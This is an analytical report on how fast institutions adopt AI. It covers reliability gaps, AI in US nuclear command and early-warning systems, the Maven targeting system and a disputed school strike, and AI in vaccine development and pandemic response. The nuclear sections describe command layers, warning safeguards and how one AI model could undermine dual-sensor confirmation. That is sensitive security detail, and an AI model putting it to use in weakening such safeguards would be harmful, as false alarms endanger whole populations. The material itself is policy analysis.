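None of these surveys measures whether institutions depend on AI for consequential decisions, so this measure, unlike the other three, has no percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor offer indirect evidence from about 50 applications that they and their co-authors had earlier compiled. These applications are used to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical models that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

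They read this as a lag of decades between invention and use. The agencies may instead have had little to gain. A complex model is often barely more accurate than a simple one at predicting a person's future from a few dozen facts, and it is harder to explain in court. The list also predates the current generation of AI, so it is better evidence that institutions have been cautious than of how long they will remain so.

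Narayanan and Kapoor begin their explanation of this caution with how products improve. Developers release something, watch it fail, fix it and release it again. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through this loop in a few hours because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a gap between capability and reliability, meaning that a system can often do a task long before anyone can rely on it to do so.

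In February 2026, researchers proposed that developers measure the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Suppose two systems each read 90% of hospital scans correctly. If one always fails on the same type of scan, the hospital can send that type to a radiologist. If the other fails unpredictably, a radiologist has to check every scan, and the system saves little work.

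In May, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google did not define what would count as human help, check whether the agents had copied existing code, or release the code or logs. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, but they object that nobody outside Google can tell how often such a run would succeed.

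Another obstacle is that staff learn much of what an organisation knows on the job, and nobody writes it down. Developers may therefore have to learn the same lessons again in each hospital or utility, and privacy rules limit what these organisations can share with each other. Testing can also miss errors that seem obvious afterwards. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. A similar oversight in a system that controls a power station could be disastrous.

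Regulation slows adoption further, through bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly approve, but they take seriously the worry that the rules for high-risk AI are already too burdensome. Accidents can also lead to new restrictions. After the 2010 "flash crash", when share prices plunged within minutes and automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy, and societies limit how many they allow.

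Better models will weaken some of these obstacles more than others. An agent that can read an organisation's files and question its staff might pick up much of the tacit knowledge, but it cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Regulation could become a smaller or a larger obstacle, since AI can help prepare the evidence for an approval, but a more powerful system may face stricter requirements.

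### The case for expecting fast adoption

People who expected slow progress in AI have a poor recent record. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. AI was underestimated most by the public and by superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

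FrontierMath measures progress in methods, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with any amount of such progress. Revenue is harder for them to dismiss. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Spending on that scale is better evidence of adoption than the use of free chatbots, which people may open out of curiosity. It is still only about a thousandth of world output, and the total does not show how much came from software firms and how much from hospitals or power companies.

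AI agents can now also finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the estimate was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, with the length doubling about every 3.6 months. Progress this fast undermines any forecast of slow adoption that assumes AI will stay about as capable as it is now.

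METR's headline figure, though, is for tasks that agents complete only half the time. That success rate is already very useful in programming, because a programmer whose agent fails can run the tests, discard the code and start again. A grid operator cannot undo a blackout, so a control room needs greater reliability. Agents will become more reliable as the length of task they can complete increases, but METR's figure doesn't show how soon they will be reliable enough for a control room.

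The adoption figures are a fairer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but so far they are too noisy to settle it. If the share of working hours in which people use AI kept growing as it did up to the second quarter of 2026, it would reach half within seven or eight years, much sooner than the "decades" they forecast. If the calculation ends with the lower August figure instead, reaching half would take about sixteen years, so a single quarter's data doubles the estimate. Neither projection covers what institutions do with AI once they have it.

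### From software to hospitals, grids and armed forces

Fast uptake in software is weak evidence that these institutions will adopt AI quickly, because programming has nearly every feature that makes adoption easy. The work is already digital, tests catch many errors within minutes, and programmers can undo most mistakes and often choose their own tools. A hospital that wants AI to adjust drug doses needs agreement from doctors, managers, lawyers and perhaps a regulator, and it may not discover an error until a patient is harmed.

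Hospitals and armies may adopt AI almost as quickly as banks do for programming, scheduling staff, ordering supplies and writing reports, even if they are slower to use it in other work. The Census figures for health care are consistent with this.

A useful test would compare people who do the same job in different institutions. If programmers at hospitals, utilities and defence ministries adopt AI agents as fast as programmers at technology companies, then those institutions are not especially slow, and any delay in their riskier work comes from the nature of that work. If they trail by several years even in writing ordinary software, the delay in consequential decisions will probably be longer. A survey could test this using the task-level questions from Bick and colleagues, if it reached enough people in each institution.

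Measuring dependence on AI requires different evidence from measuring its use. A hospital that cancels procedures when its AI breaks down depends on it, and so does a utility that has switched off its old forecasting system. Many staff can use AI without the institution depending on it, if work carries on as usual during an outage. Regulators could record when each AI system passed its trials and when the institution retired the system it replaced. If that interval shrinks as models improve, it would support the view that adoption will be fast, even in the most cautious fields. If the interval stays the same while models keep improving at their present rate, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what sets the pace of adoption.

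## How soon could AI change nuclear command systems?

AI could change nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) without waiting decades for new equipment, because AI is mostly software. The military can load new software onto an old computer, or send an old command post reports that an AI helped to write. The equipment itself changes slowly. The United States has kept some of it for half a century, and the Minuteman III missile, which would carry out a launch order, entered service in 1970 and may stay on alert until 2050.

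### From sensor to launch crew

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) divides the American system into four layers. Sensors detect missiles. Leaders assess a warning and decide what to do at command posts on the ground and in the air. Communication links, which the military calls transport, carry data in and orders out. The last layer, "shooters", consists of the missiles, submarines and bombers.

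A long-range missile fired at the United States by another country would arrive in less than thirty minutes. Satellites would detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff, and radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track it through space. Warning officers would want both satellite and radar data under a rule called dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. The rule is that a warning should rest on two independent sources that work by different physical principles, so that one kind of fault cannot produce a convincing false alarm.

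If the officers judged the attack real, they would bring the President into a conference with military leaders. Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. The order would go out as a coded message from the Pentagon, from Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha or, if an attack had destroyed both, from an aircraft. Crews in missile bunkers, submarines and bombers would check that the message was genuine, then carry out the order.

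The military sums up what this system must do as "always/never". The President's order must always get through, even after an attack has destroyed part of the network, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These aims conflict. For example, an extra communication link makes a genuine order more likely to arrive, but it also gives a false order another way to enter the network.

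Day to day, NC3 staff monitor foreign forces, revise war plans, train crews and repair equipment. AI could help with all of this long before anyone would let it play a role in launch orders.

The US nuclear command system consists of many separate systems, so no single upgrade would bring AI to all of it. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250. Gebara (2026), a senior Air Force general, put the number at "over 150" in his testimony to Congress, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, and said the Department of the Air Force manages about three quarters of them. Neither source lists the systems, so the figures may differ only because people count the systems differently.

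### How often the hardware changes

The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service and from *National Security Snapshot* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Cortino and Murphy and Gebara supply some of the planned dates. The first Milstar satellite reached orbit in 1994, though official sources often date the satellites to the 1980s, when the programme was in development.

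| Equipment | In use from | Successor | When the successor arrives | Interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program warning satellites | 1970s | SBIRS satellites | 2011 | 30 to 40 |
| SBIRS warning satellites | 2011 | Next-Gen OPIR satellites | First launch planned for 2026 | 15 |
| Milstar protected communications satellites | 1994 | AEHF satellites | First launch 2010, full changeover 2025 | 16 to 31 |
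| E-4 airborne command post | 1970s | E-4C | Mid to late 2030s | 55 to 70 |
| E-6 aircraft that relay orders to submarines | 1989 | E-130J | Late 2020s, though the E-6B could fly until 2038 | About 40 to 49 |
| Minuteman III missile | 1970 | Sentinel missile | Early 2030s, though Minuteman could serve until 2050 | 60 to 80 |

Satellites are replaced most often because they wear out where nobody can repair them. Engineers can keep an aircraft flying almost indefinitely. When the B-52 bomber entered service in 1955, the Air Force expected it to last 20 years. The Air Force now plans to fly it into the 2050s, according to GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026).

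Replacements take so long partly because NC3 equipment has to work during and after a nuclear attack. Engineers must harden it against jamming, cyberattack and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The company building the E-4C won its contract in April 2024 and started from existing aircraft, but it still has several years of testing ahead. Nuclear certification adds further checks. A new building for storing and maintaining weapons at a base in Wyoming fell behind schedule when problems emerged during its handover to the government.

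The military also can't shut the system down while it replaces the parts. The Air Force has to replace more than 600 Minuteman III facilities across five states while keeping missiles ready to launch around the clock. GAO found that the Air Force had no risk management plan for this transition, which the service considers the most complex project in its history.

Each new part must work with many others. The first AEHF satellite was launched in 2010. In February 2024, the head of STRATCOM told Congress that the satellites were all in place but that command posts were still waiting for some of the terminals they needed to use them. Two years later, the Air Force was still upgrading terminals on its B-52s. That work is one of 13 B-52 upgrades, ten of which have run into problems with cost, schedule or performance. Some of the upgrades depend on each other. For example, technicians have to remove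 an old radio to make room for parts of the new radar.

Sentinel shows how procurement and budgets can delay a nuclear programme by years. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reports that its expected cost rose from $77.7 billion to about $160 billion, largely because of the silos and launch centres. The increase triggered a review required by law, and in July 2024 the Pentagon withdrew its 2020 approval for full development. It expected to decide on a new approval by the end of 2026. The first flight has slipped by about four years, to March 2028, so Minuteman may have to serve 14 years longer than planned.

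Secrecy probably also slows the work, since engineers need security clearances and programmes can share fewer lessons. Its effect is hard to measure from outside. For example, GAO had to leave sensitive schedule details out of the public version of its B-52 report.

But much of the delay was a choice. After the Cold War, American leaders turned their attention to terrorism and put off modernising NC3, and until 2018 no single commander was responsible for all of it. The country has moved much faster when its leaders felt threatened. By 1957 the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the United States, and American radars could not detect it. In 1961 the Air Force finished a new radar network to detect such missiles. The intervals in the table are therefore better evidence of how long the United States has been willing to wait than of how quickly it could act.

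The present round of replacements may also be the last for a long time. In Salem's report for *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*, Admiral Richard Correll, the current head of STRATCOM, calls it a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort. If designers build equipment now with too little computing power or too few data connections for AI, those limits may last until the 2060s.

### Adding AI without replacing the hardware

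The Space Force, which runs the missile-warning satellites, already updates some of its software far more often than its hardware. Officials expected to deliver new capabilities every year for FORGE, its new ground system for processing the satellites' data, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment* (2025). Developers add applications to a common framework, so they could add an AI tool the same way.

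FORGE went first to a centre in Colorado that provides intelligence about battlefield events. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, expects that by early 2027 FORGE will support the squadron that watches for missile attacks day and night. The software will handle data from both today's satellites and their successors, so it can be used before the new satellites are ready.

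AI could do several jobs in early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other tools could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or spot readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting faults would address a known danger, since in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show incoming missiles that did not exist.

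In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, invited bids for software to combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into a single picture of space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Each alert would come with a confidence score and could go to an analyst who makes the decision, to a person who supervises the software, or straight into an automated process.

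Peck describes this as a missile defence project, and it may never enter the formal chain of nuclear command. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also foresee a key role for AI in Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield. But some radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, so a tool that the military adopts to aim interceptors, where seconds matter, could end up influencing what the President hears about an attack.

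AI could affect a nuclear decision even if none of the 250 systems in NC3 changed. For example, an intelligence agency might use AI to summarise intercepted messages, and the summary might wrongly suggest that a rival is preparing to strike. An officer who has read it may then interpret an ambiguous radar track as a missile.

But software can be delayed too. GAO reports that Sentinel's software is progressing more slowly than expected and that its design is still unfinished. AI coding tools might help with this, though not with digging silos. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) also describes the Pentagon as giving nuclear AI a lower priority than AI for intelligence, planning and office work, although it mentions continuing work on AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

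AI could plausibly help American crews sort missile-warning data before 2030. But the integration delay would continue for as long as crews kept their existing checks, because they would not yet be relying on the AI. They might run the old and new processes side by side for many years, since only a real attack would fully test the new one. AI that depends on new aircraft or missiles is unlikely to arrive before the 2030s.

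### Maven and the Minab school strike

Conventional forces have adopted AI much faster. Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helps staff analyse intelligence and identify targets. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026). By June the US military was working on an AI agent meant to give commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

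Adoption has been uneven even here. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that some early results have fallen short of the hype. Still, conventional forces and nuclear command belong to the same department, so the contrast between them suggests that nuclear command is adopting AI slowly more because of the nature of nuclear work than because of military bureaucracy in general. Commanders in a conventional war can see within hours whether a tool helped and adjust how they use it, but nobody has that kind of experience with nuclear war.

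A strike on the first day of the Iran war hit an elementary school in Minab. By Agahi's figures, it killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

The role of AI in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir maintained that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what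 role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." (June 2026).

If outdated intelligence was the main cause, officers working without AI could have made the same mistake. They might have caught it, though, with fewer targets to choose and more time for each. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI shortens the time in which anyone can step in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

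### Delay or deliberate exclusion?

In nuclear command, the launch decision is a case of deliberate exclusion, while checking sensors for faults is a case of delay.

The American rules cover different parts of the chain. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence. Congress adopted its own policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 financial year, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that humans must take positive action to carry it out. This statement of policy does not prohibit AI in early warning or planning.

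In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their agreement was narrower than the American review because it did not mention the information used to make that decision.

The two countries returned to the subject in November 2026, when President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement would be broader than the 2024 pledge, but Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included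 it, which makes it harder to hold either government to it.

None of these commitments specifies how much a human must understand or how long they must have to object. A president who approved an AI's recommendation after thirty seconds would comply with most of them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

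Keeping satellite and radar warnings separate until a person has seen both would be a useful safeguard. If, for illustration, each system independently raised a false alarm on one day in a thousand, both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. If the military then passed both streams of data through one AI model that had a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of making both show an attack, false alarms that appear to have two sources would become about eleven times as common. The President would still make the final decision, but would lose much of the protection that dual phenomenology, the use of two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, is supposed to provide.

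### Russia, China and the other nuclear states

Far less is public about how other governments might use AI in nuclear command. Britain and France committed to human control alongside the United States in 2022. Russia did not join that commitment or the 2024 statement. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have disclosed little about their plans.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system meant to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders. In most published accounts, officers in a bunker make the final decision. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. It predates modern AI, but a government that fears a sudden attack on its leadership might see a reason to automate more of the system.

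Russia may have less old equipment to slow its adoption of AI. Gebara reports that Russia claimed to have upgraded 95% of its nuclear forces by February 2024. Russia is also developing a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that can navigate on its own. Neither the claim nor the vehicle shows that Russia has put AI into its warning or launch systems.

According to Gebara, China is moving towards a policy of launch on warning, which means firing back when sensors detect an attack, before the incoming missiles land. Gebara was asking Congress for money and so had reason to stress the threat. If the assessment is right, China's leaders will depend much more on the accuracy of their sensors and will have only minutes to decide, whereas a country prepared to absorb an attack before responding can wait until it is certain. China is building much of this capability now, so it could include AI from the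 start, much as Japan's small weaving firms skipped steam power.

### Would slower integration make war less likely?

People who want AI in nuclear warning sooner can cite a history of false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Better software might have recognised the reflections, and it could help a tired crew identify a false alarm today. Developers can test this ability on real data, since countries launch hundreds of rockets into space every year and a good warning system should not mistake any of them for an attack.

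The same incident also supports caution. Petrov distrusted a new system and used knowledge that was not in its data. An AI that presented a detailed, confident account of an attack might have been harder to overrule. Developers would have to train and test such an AI on simulations, because they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack. An enemy could also study the system and look for ways to fool it.

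The effect of faster AI analysis depends largely on how the saved time is used. If AI cuts the analysis of a warning from five minutes to one, a president could gain four minutes to consult advisers and call the other side's leaders. The military might instead plan for faster responses, leaving the president no extra time to decide. The choice would be political, and the pressure in a crisis would favour speed.

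AI used to prevent missile launches could make nuclear war more likely. In The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, Daniel Boguslaw describes the growing use of AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy's missile launch and prevent it through sabotage, cyberattack or a military strike. A country that feared losing its missiles this way would have a reason to fire them early or give more people the authority to launch. Keeping AI out of American NC3 would not remove that fear, since much of the threat would come from conventional forces and intelligence agencies.

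In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll argues that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for military use will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He also wants to preserve human judgment and reduce the risk of miscalculation. But if rival governments believe they are competing for such an advantage, they have a reason to cut their trials short.

The case for delay is strongest for AI that predicts an enemy's intentions or recommends a response, because nobody can test it properly and a mistake could start a war. It is much weaker for AI that finds faulty sensors or protects networks from intruders, because people can check the results in peacetime. A military could first run a warning tool alongside the existing system, with no power to alert anyone, and investigate every case where their outputs differed. That would take years, but it would give commanders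 evidence about how the AI fails before they had to rely on it in a crisis.

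## How soon could AI improve defences against pandemics?

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, but making it, testing it and getting permission to use it in the United States took another 340 days. Faster design would therefore have made almost no difference to when the vaccine became available. AI could help much more with diseases for which nobody yet knows how to make a vaccine. Some of the stages after design take months because of rules and budgets that governments can change.

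### Where the time went in 2020

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From publication of the virus's genome to a finished design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making a first batch and preparing a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first result on efficacy | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
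| Further safety data, review and emergency authorisation | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

If an AI had designed Moderna's vaccine the instant scientists published the virus's genome, authorisation would have come on 16 December 2020 instead of 18 December. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, which also uses mRNA (genetic instructions that cells follow to make a piece of the virus), on 2 December, 326 days after the genome's publication.

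Vaccine design is harder than Moderna's two days suggest. The company could reuse years of research on the related coronavirus that causes MERS. By 2017, researchers knew how to lock that virus's spike protein into the shape that best trains the immune system. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent for HIV, which still has no vaccine after four decades of research. If the next pandemic virus comes from a family that scientists barely know, an AI that could find the right target might save years.

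### Detection and sequencing

On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans news and social media, flagged unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, 24 days before the city's lockdown began. It rated the alert three out of five for seriousness. A better AI might have given a higher rating, but many governments did little even after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency at the end of January.

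Sequencing was quick too. A team in Shanghai received a sample on 3 January and had the whole genome by 5 January. It published the genome on 11 January, after the Chinese authorities had told laboratories not to release such data. AI can now help predict the shapes of a new virus's proteins from its genome, or compare its genes with those of known viruses, but only once somebody shares the sequence.

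Developers also need physical samples to check that their tests work. According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), access to samples is still a major bottleneck. Governments adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but in January 2026 they were still negotiating the part on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

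Manufacturing faults and regulation can delay testing even after a good test has been designed. German researchers had a COVID-19 test design ready by mid-January 2020, but the United States had little testing capacity for most of February. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made its own kit, which had a faulty component, and until 29 February federal rules kept most other American laboratories from using their own tests without authorisation.

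### AI-designed vaccines and drugs in trials

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge reported the first human test of an AI-designed vaccine. Gavi's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* describes it as designed entirely by AI. The News International's *AI breakthrough* (2026) specifies that AI produced the antigen, the component the immune system learns to recognise, from the genetic codes of several known coronaviruses. The vaccine is meant to protect against a wide range of coronaviruses, including those behind SARS, MERS and COVID-19, according to South China Morning Post's *First AI-designed ‘universal vaccine’ tested in humans* (2026). The work is at an early stage, and versions for flu and Ebola are in development.

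A broad coronavirus vaccine could save far more time than faster vaccine design does, because researchers could finish most of the trials before an outbreak. But first human trials mainly test safety and immune response. Nobody can measure protection against a virus that has not appeared yet, so a health ministry would have to buy doses without knowing whether they would work against it. Even if the next trials go well, such a vaccine probably won't be licensed before the 2030s unless an emergency speeds up the process.

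AI-designed drugs are further along. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received its drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a Phase III trial, the large final test before approval. Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing a biological target to choosing a molecule in early 2021. Clinical development has taken more than five years since then and is not over. The company calls the trial the world's first Phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI. The claim covers only generative AI, as zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found using physics simulations and machine learning, reached Phase III in 2023.

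AI would also save time if its drugs failed less often. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety. That is above the industry average. About 40% had passed Phase II, which is the first real test of whether a drug works, and that rate is roughly average. So far, AI seems to be better than the industry at picking safe drugs but not at picking effective ones, though the Phase II sample was small and AI may still prove better at both.

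The same bottleneck shows up across science. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, conclude that the constraint is moving to physical experiments and validation. Google sells AI, so they had little reason to play down its benefits.

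A laboratory that runs the same number of experiments may discover more if it can choose them from a longer and better backlog. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics, reports that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who sign up for such a plan are likely to be enthusiasts. The respondents' main reason was faster completion of research tasks. This is compatible with experiments still waiting to be run, since reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's requests.

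### Trials and approval

A large vaccine trial has to wait for people to fall ill. Moderna's first efficacy result came from 95 cases of COVID-19, 90 among volunteers who had received a placebo and five among those who had received the vaccine. Efficacy is one minus the ratio of the two, or about 94%, since the groups were equal in size. The waiting time is roughly:

time = placebo cases needed ÷ (people on placebo × rate of new cases)

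Vaccine trials were fast in 2020 partly because so many people were falling ill. Suppose that 15,000 people receive a placebo and 0.6% of them fall ill each month, which gives 90 cases in one month. If the outbreak were a tenth as intense, reaching 90 cases would take ten months, or ten times as many volunteers.

AI can help predict where infections will happen, though it cannot make them happen sooner. Johnson & Johnson used forecasts from a model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help place its 2020 trial sites where cases were likely to rise. AI can also find eligible patients in medical records and prepare the paperwork.

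Other delays are biological. Moderna's two doses were given four weeks apart, and the trial's main analysis counted only cases that began at least two weeks after the second dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose for at least half the volunteers. An instant FDA review would have saved only the 18 days the agency took to review Moderna's application.

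Trials of existing drugs can be much faster. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020 and announced on 16 June, 89 days later, that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. Doctors could prescribe it the same day. The trial moved quickly because hospitals across the country used one simple protocol and submitted little data beyond what they already collected. AI could help choose which existing drugs to test, but RECOVERY also depended on a national health service that could enrol thousands of patients.

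### Production, delivery and uptake

In early 2021 Pfizer needed about 110 days to make a batch of vaccine, much of it for quality tests, and expected to cut this to about 60. It had already halved its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because it could not get enough suitable raw materials in time. AI can spot defects, adjust a process and plan deliveries, but it helps much less when a company is short of a special ingredient or a sterile filling line.

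Half the world's people had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine by about November 2021, eleven months after Britain began vaccinating. People in poor countries generally waited longest. Production, purchasing and delivery together therefore took about as long as the work from sequencing the virus's genome to authorising a vaccine.

In rich countries, people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine soon became the main limit on uptake. Every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021, yet about a quarter were not fully vaccinated at the end of the year. Chatbots might answer worried people's questions at any hour, but other people can use the same technology to spread false claims, and public trust may well matter more than either use.

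### Can the wait be cut to 100 days?

People who expect faster progress can point out that COVID-19 vaccines were developed years faster than any earlier vaccine. The mumps vaccine, the usual example of a fast one, took about four years in the 1960s. In 2020, companies overlapped trial phases that they normally run one after another, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as it came in. These changes did not need advanced AI, and they are strong evidence that much of the usual delay comes from limited funding and caution.

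Human-challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could shorten the wait further. They helped a cholera vaccine win FDA approval in 2016. With Moderna's dosing schedule, a challenge trial would take at least eight weeks: four between doses, two for immunity to build and about two to watch for infection. That is half the 112 days the large trial took. Britain ran a COVID-19 challenge study with 36 young volunteers, but it began in 2021, after vaccination had started.

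Small trials reveal little about rare harms. If none of *n* volunteers has a given side effect, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% after 100 people have been vaccinated and 1 in 5,000 after 15,000. A regulator could therefore accept a challenge trial as proof of efficacy and still want thousands of people vaccinated to check for side effects. Infecting volunteers is also much harder to justify when the disease often kills young adults and has no treatment.

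The best precedent for speed is the updating of existing vaccines. On 30 June 2022 the FDA asked manufacturers to add a component against new Omicron variants to their COVID-19 boosters. It authorised the updated boosters 62 days later, on 31 August, based on human data from similar boosters and mouse data for the new version. Regulators treat annual flu vaccine updates in much the same way. If they would accept a vaccine for a new virus as a variation on a familiar one, most of the 2020 timetable would no longer apply. But a new virus is a much bigger change than a new variant, so regulators would need evidence from related viruses that researchers had gathered in advance.

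This is roughly the plan behind the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 group of rich democracies backed in 2021. The mission aims to have three things within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat: accurate rapid tests, a first treatment, and a vaccine that has emergency authorisation and is ready for production at scale. For COVID-19, the deadline would have been 20 April 2020, counting from when the genome was published. Moderna took 65 days to dose its first volunteer, which would have left 35 days for all the trials and the regulatory review. The target is realistic only if developers have already tested a similar vaccine and made arrangements with factories and regulators.

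Progress on that preparation has been poor. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, reported in January 2026 that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates had advanced since its previous scorecard. Those for Ebola and Rift Valley fever entered Phase II, and one for mpox entered Phase III. In the 2024 financial year, research funding fell by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other priority diseases the Secretariat was already tracking. Research on H5N1 bird flu received just $50 million, about as much as research on SARS and MERS did before COVID-19.

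Funding for technologies that can serve many diseases, the kind of spending the mission most needs, rose by 21% that year. But in August 2025, the United States cancelled 22 mRNA projects worth up to $500 million. The Secretariat expects AI to shorten development and wants funders to treat it as a core technology. However, using AI to propose more candidates will not help much if developers cannot afford to test the ones they already have. The Secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

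### From test scores to hospital wards

Hospitals may be the first to see a new disease, and AI has become very good at diagnosis, at least in simulations. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* describes how the system's "orchestrator" directs a simulated panel of medical experts. The panel decides what to ask the patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as the results come in, whereas most earlier systems received all the information at once.

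MAI-DxO, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. A version of MAI-DxO designed to save money scored 81% on the difficult cases.

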